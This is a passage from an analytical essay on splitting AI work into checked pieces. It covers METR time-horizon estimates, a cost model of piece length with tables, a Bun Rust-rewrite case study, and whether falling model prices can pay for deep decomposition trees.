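Ought's 15-minute limit made sense when no model could do even 15 minutes of useful work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how far this has changed. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model is expected to complete half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, at one hour. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

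A model that can work for 16 hours might still need small pieces for its work to be reliable. If failures come at a constant rate, a model with a 50 per cent chance of completing a 16-hour task has a 99 per cent chance of completing a task only if it takes about 14 minutes or less, which is almost exactly Ought's limit.

Splitting the work into pieces helps when each piece is checked and only the failed ones are redone. Without those checks, 64 pieces of 15 minutes, done in a row by the same model, still have a 50 per cent chance of all being right. Explaining and checking each piece also adds work.

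A simple model shows how splitting a project into smaller pieces reduces the work lost to each failure but adds explaining and checking. Suppose the project contains 64 hours of work, failures occur at a constant rate, and a perfect check at the end of each piece finds them. Explaining and checking each piece adds the equivalent of 12 minutes of work. The table gives the expected total hours, including failed attempts.

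| Length of each piece | Model with a one-hour horizon | Model with a 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 137 | 116 |
| 30 minutes | 127 | 92 |
| 1 hour | 154 | 80 |
| 2 hours | 282 | 77 |
| 4 hours | 1,075 | 80 |
| 16 hours | 4.2 million | 130 |

The best length for a piece rises from about half an hour to about two hours. In this model, it grows roughly with the square root of the horizon, so if a language model can work 16 times as long, the best pieces are only about four times as long. Splitting is still useful with better language models, but small pieces are less so. If checking takes a lot of work or misses errors, the best length increases, and if the project doesn't divide naturally into parts, the 12-minute figure is far too low.

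Assuming a constant failure rate probably underestimates models that can recover from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and attributed this mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Adapting to mistakes is much easier for a worker who remembers what it did. The 41 players in Ought's longest relay lacked that advantage, and they never found the faulty line in their program.

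Even so, a model still needs a long chain of reasoning to complete a long task. The strongest models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, such as OpenAI's o3, reached time horizons of around 110 minutes by working through many turns. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that harder tasks often inherently need more steps, and that further training doesn't seem to fit more of those steps into a single pass through the network.

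A recent software project shows how large the pieces can get. Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, not counting comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, he estimated that a small team would have needed a year to do it by hand. He spent about three hours preparing with Claude before any coding began.

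Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is not an independent test. It is also a favourable case for splitting, because Bun was already divided into parts and the old code showed what each part of the new code should do. Harth's amateurs would have had to find their program's natural divisions themselves. The example is therefore better evidence that models can carry out a huge job with a clear specification than that they can decompose a huge job that lacks one.

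### Will falling prices pay for the trees?

Decomposition trees use many model calls, but that may not matter if calls keep getting cheaper. How fast their price is falling depends heavily on what you count.

Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Their measure includes the number of tokens a model uses and takes the cheapest model that can reach the score. The Portuguese technology site Pplware gives an example in *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. In January 2025, o3-class performance on a set of doctoral-level science questions cost about $0.30 per question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 66 per cent a quarter, and the decline slows to 32 per cent a quarter two years later.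 Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a somewhat slower decline of five to ten times a year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gets a much lower figure by instead tracking the list prices of all the models on sale and adjusting for their capability. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (uncertainty range roughly 10 to 59 per cent), but it didn't fall at all in the last seven months of that period.

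The price per completed task would be more useful here, because a model with cheap tokens may not save money if it needs ten times as many. Zhu's data can't show whether that price rose or fell. One of his estimates is a rise of 0.31 a year on a logarithmic scale, another is a rise of 0.79 and a third is a fall of 0.48, and all of them are compatible with no change. He had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and had to apply them to earlier months. He has since withdrawn the per-task result in the first version of his paper. His data include only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's estimate, so they don't contradict that estimate either.

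Even the faster price decline adds only a few levels to an exponential tree. If every worker asks b sub-questions, a budget that goes 13 times as far pays for log 13 / log b more levels.

| Sub-questions per worker | Extra levels a year if prices fall 13-fold | Extra levels a year if prices fall 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

If each participant has 100 assistants, as in Ought's thought experiment, you would wait almost two years for one more level at the faster rate and about nine at the slower one. A relay gains much more because its cost grows slightly faster than its length.

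Small tasks can benefit more from falling model prices. Labelling a complaint or moving a disk will take the same ability next year as it does now, so the cost can fall as fast as the price of that level of performance. Bills rise instead for someone who always uses the best model for the hardest task it can manage. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that these bills are rising because the tasks are getting longer, and that models still complete tasks at their 50 per cent horizon for about 3 per cent of what a person would cost.

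At that price, reviewing the models' work may cost more than running them. Suppose a task would take an expert 16 hours and a model succeeds half the time. One success takes two attempts on average, which together cost about 6 per cent of what the expert would charge for the task. If the expert spends an hour reviewing each attempt, the reviews add another 12.5 per cent, about twice the cost of the models, and cheaper tokens would not reduce the cost of review.
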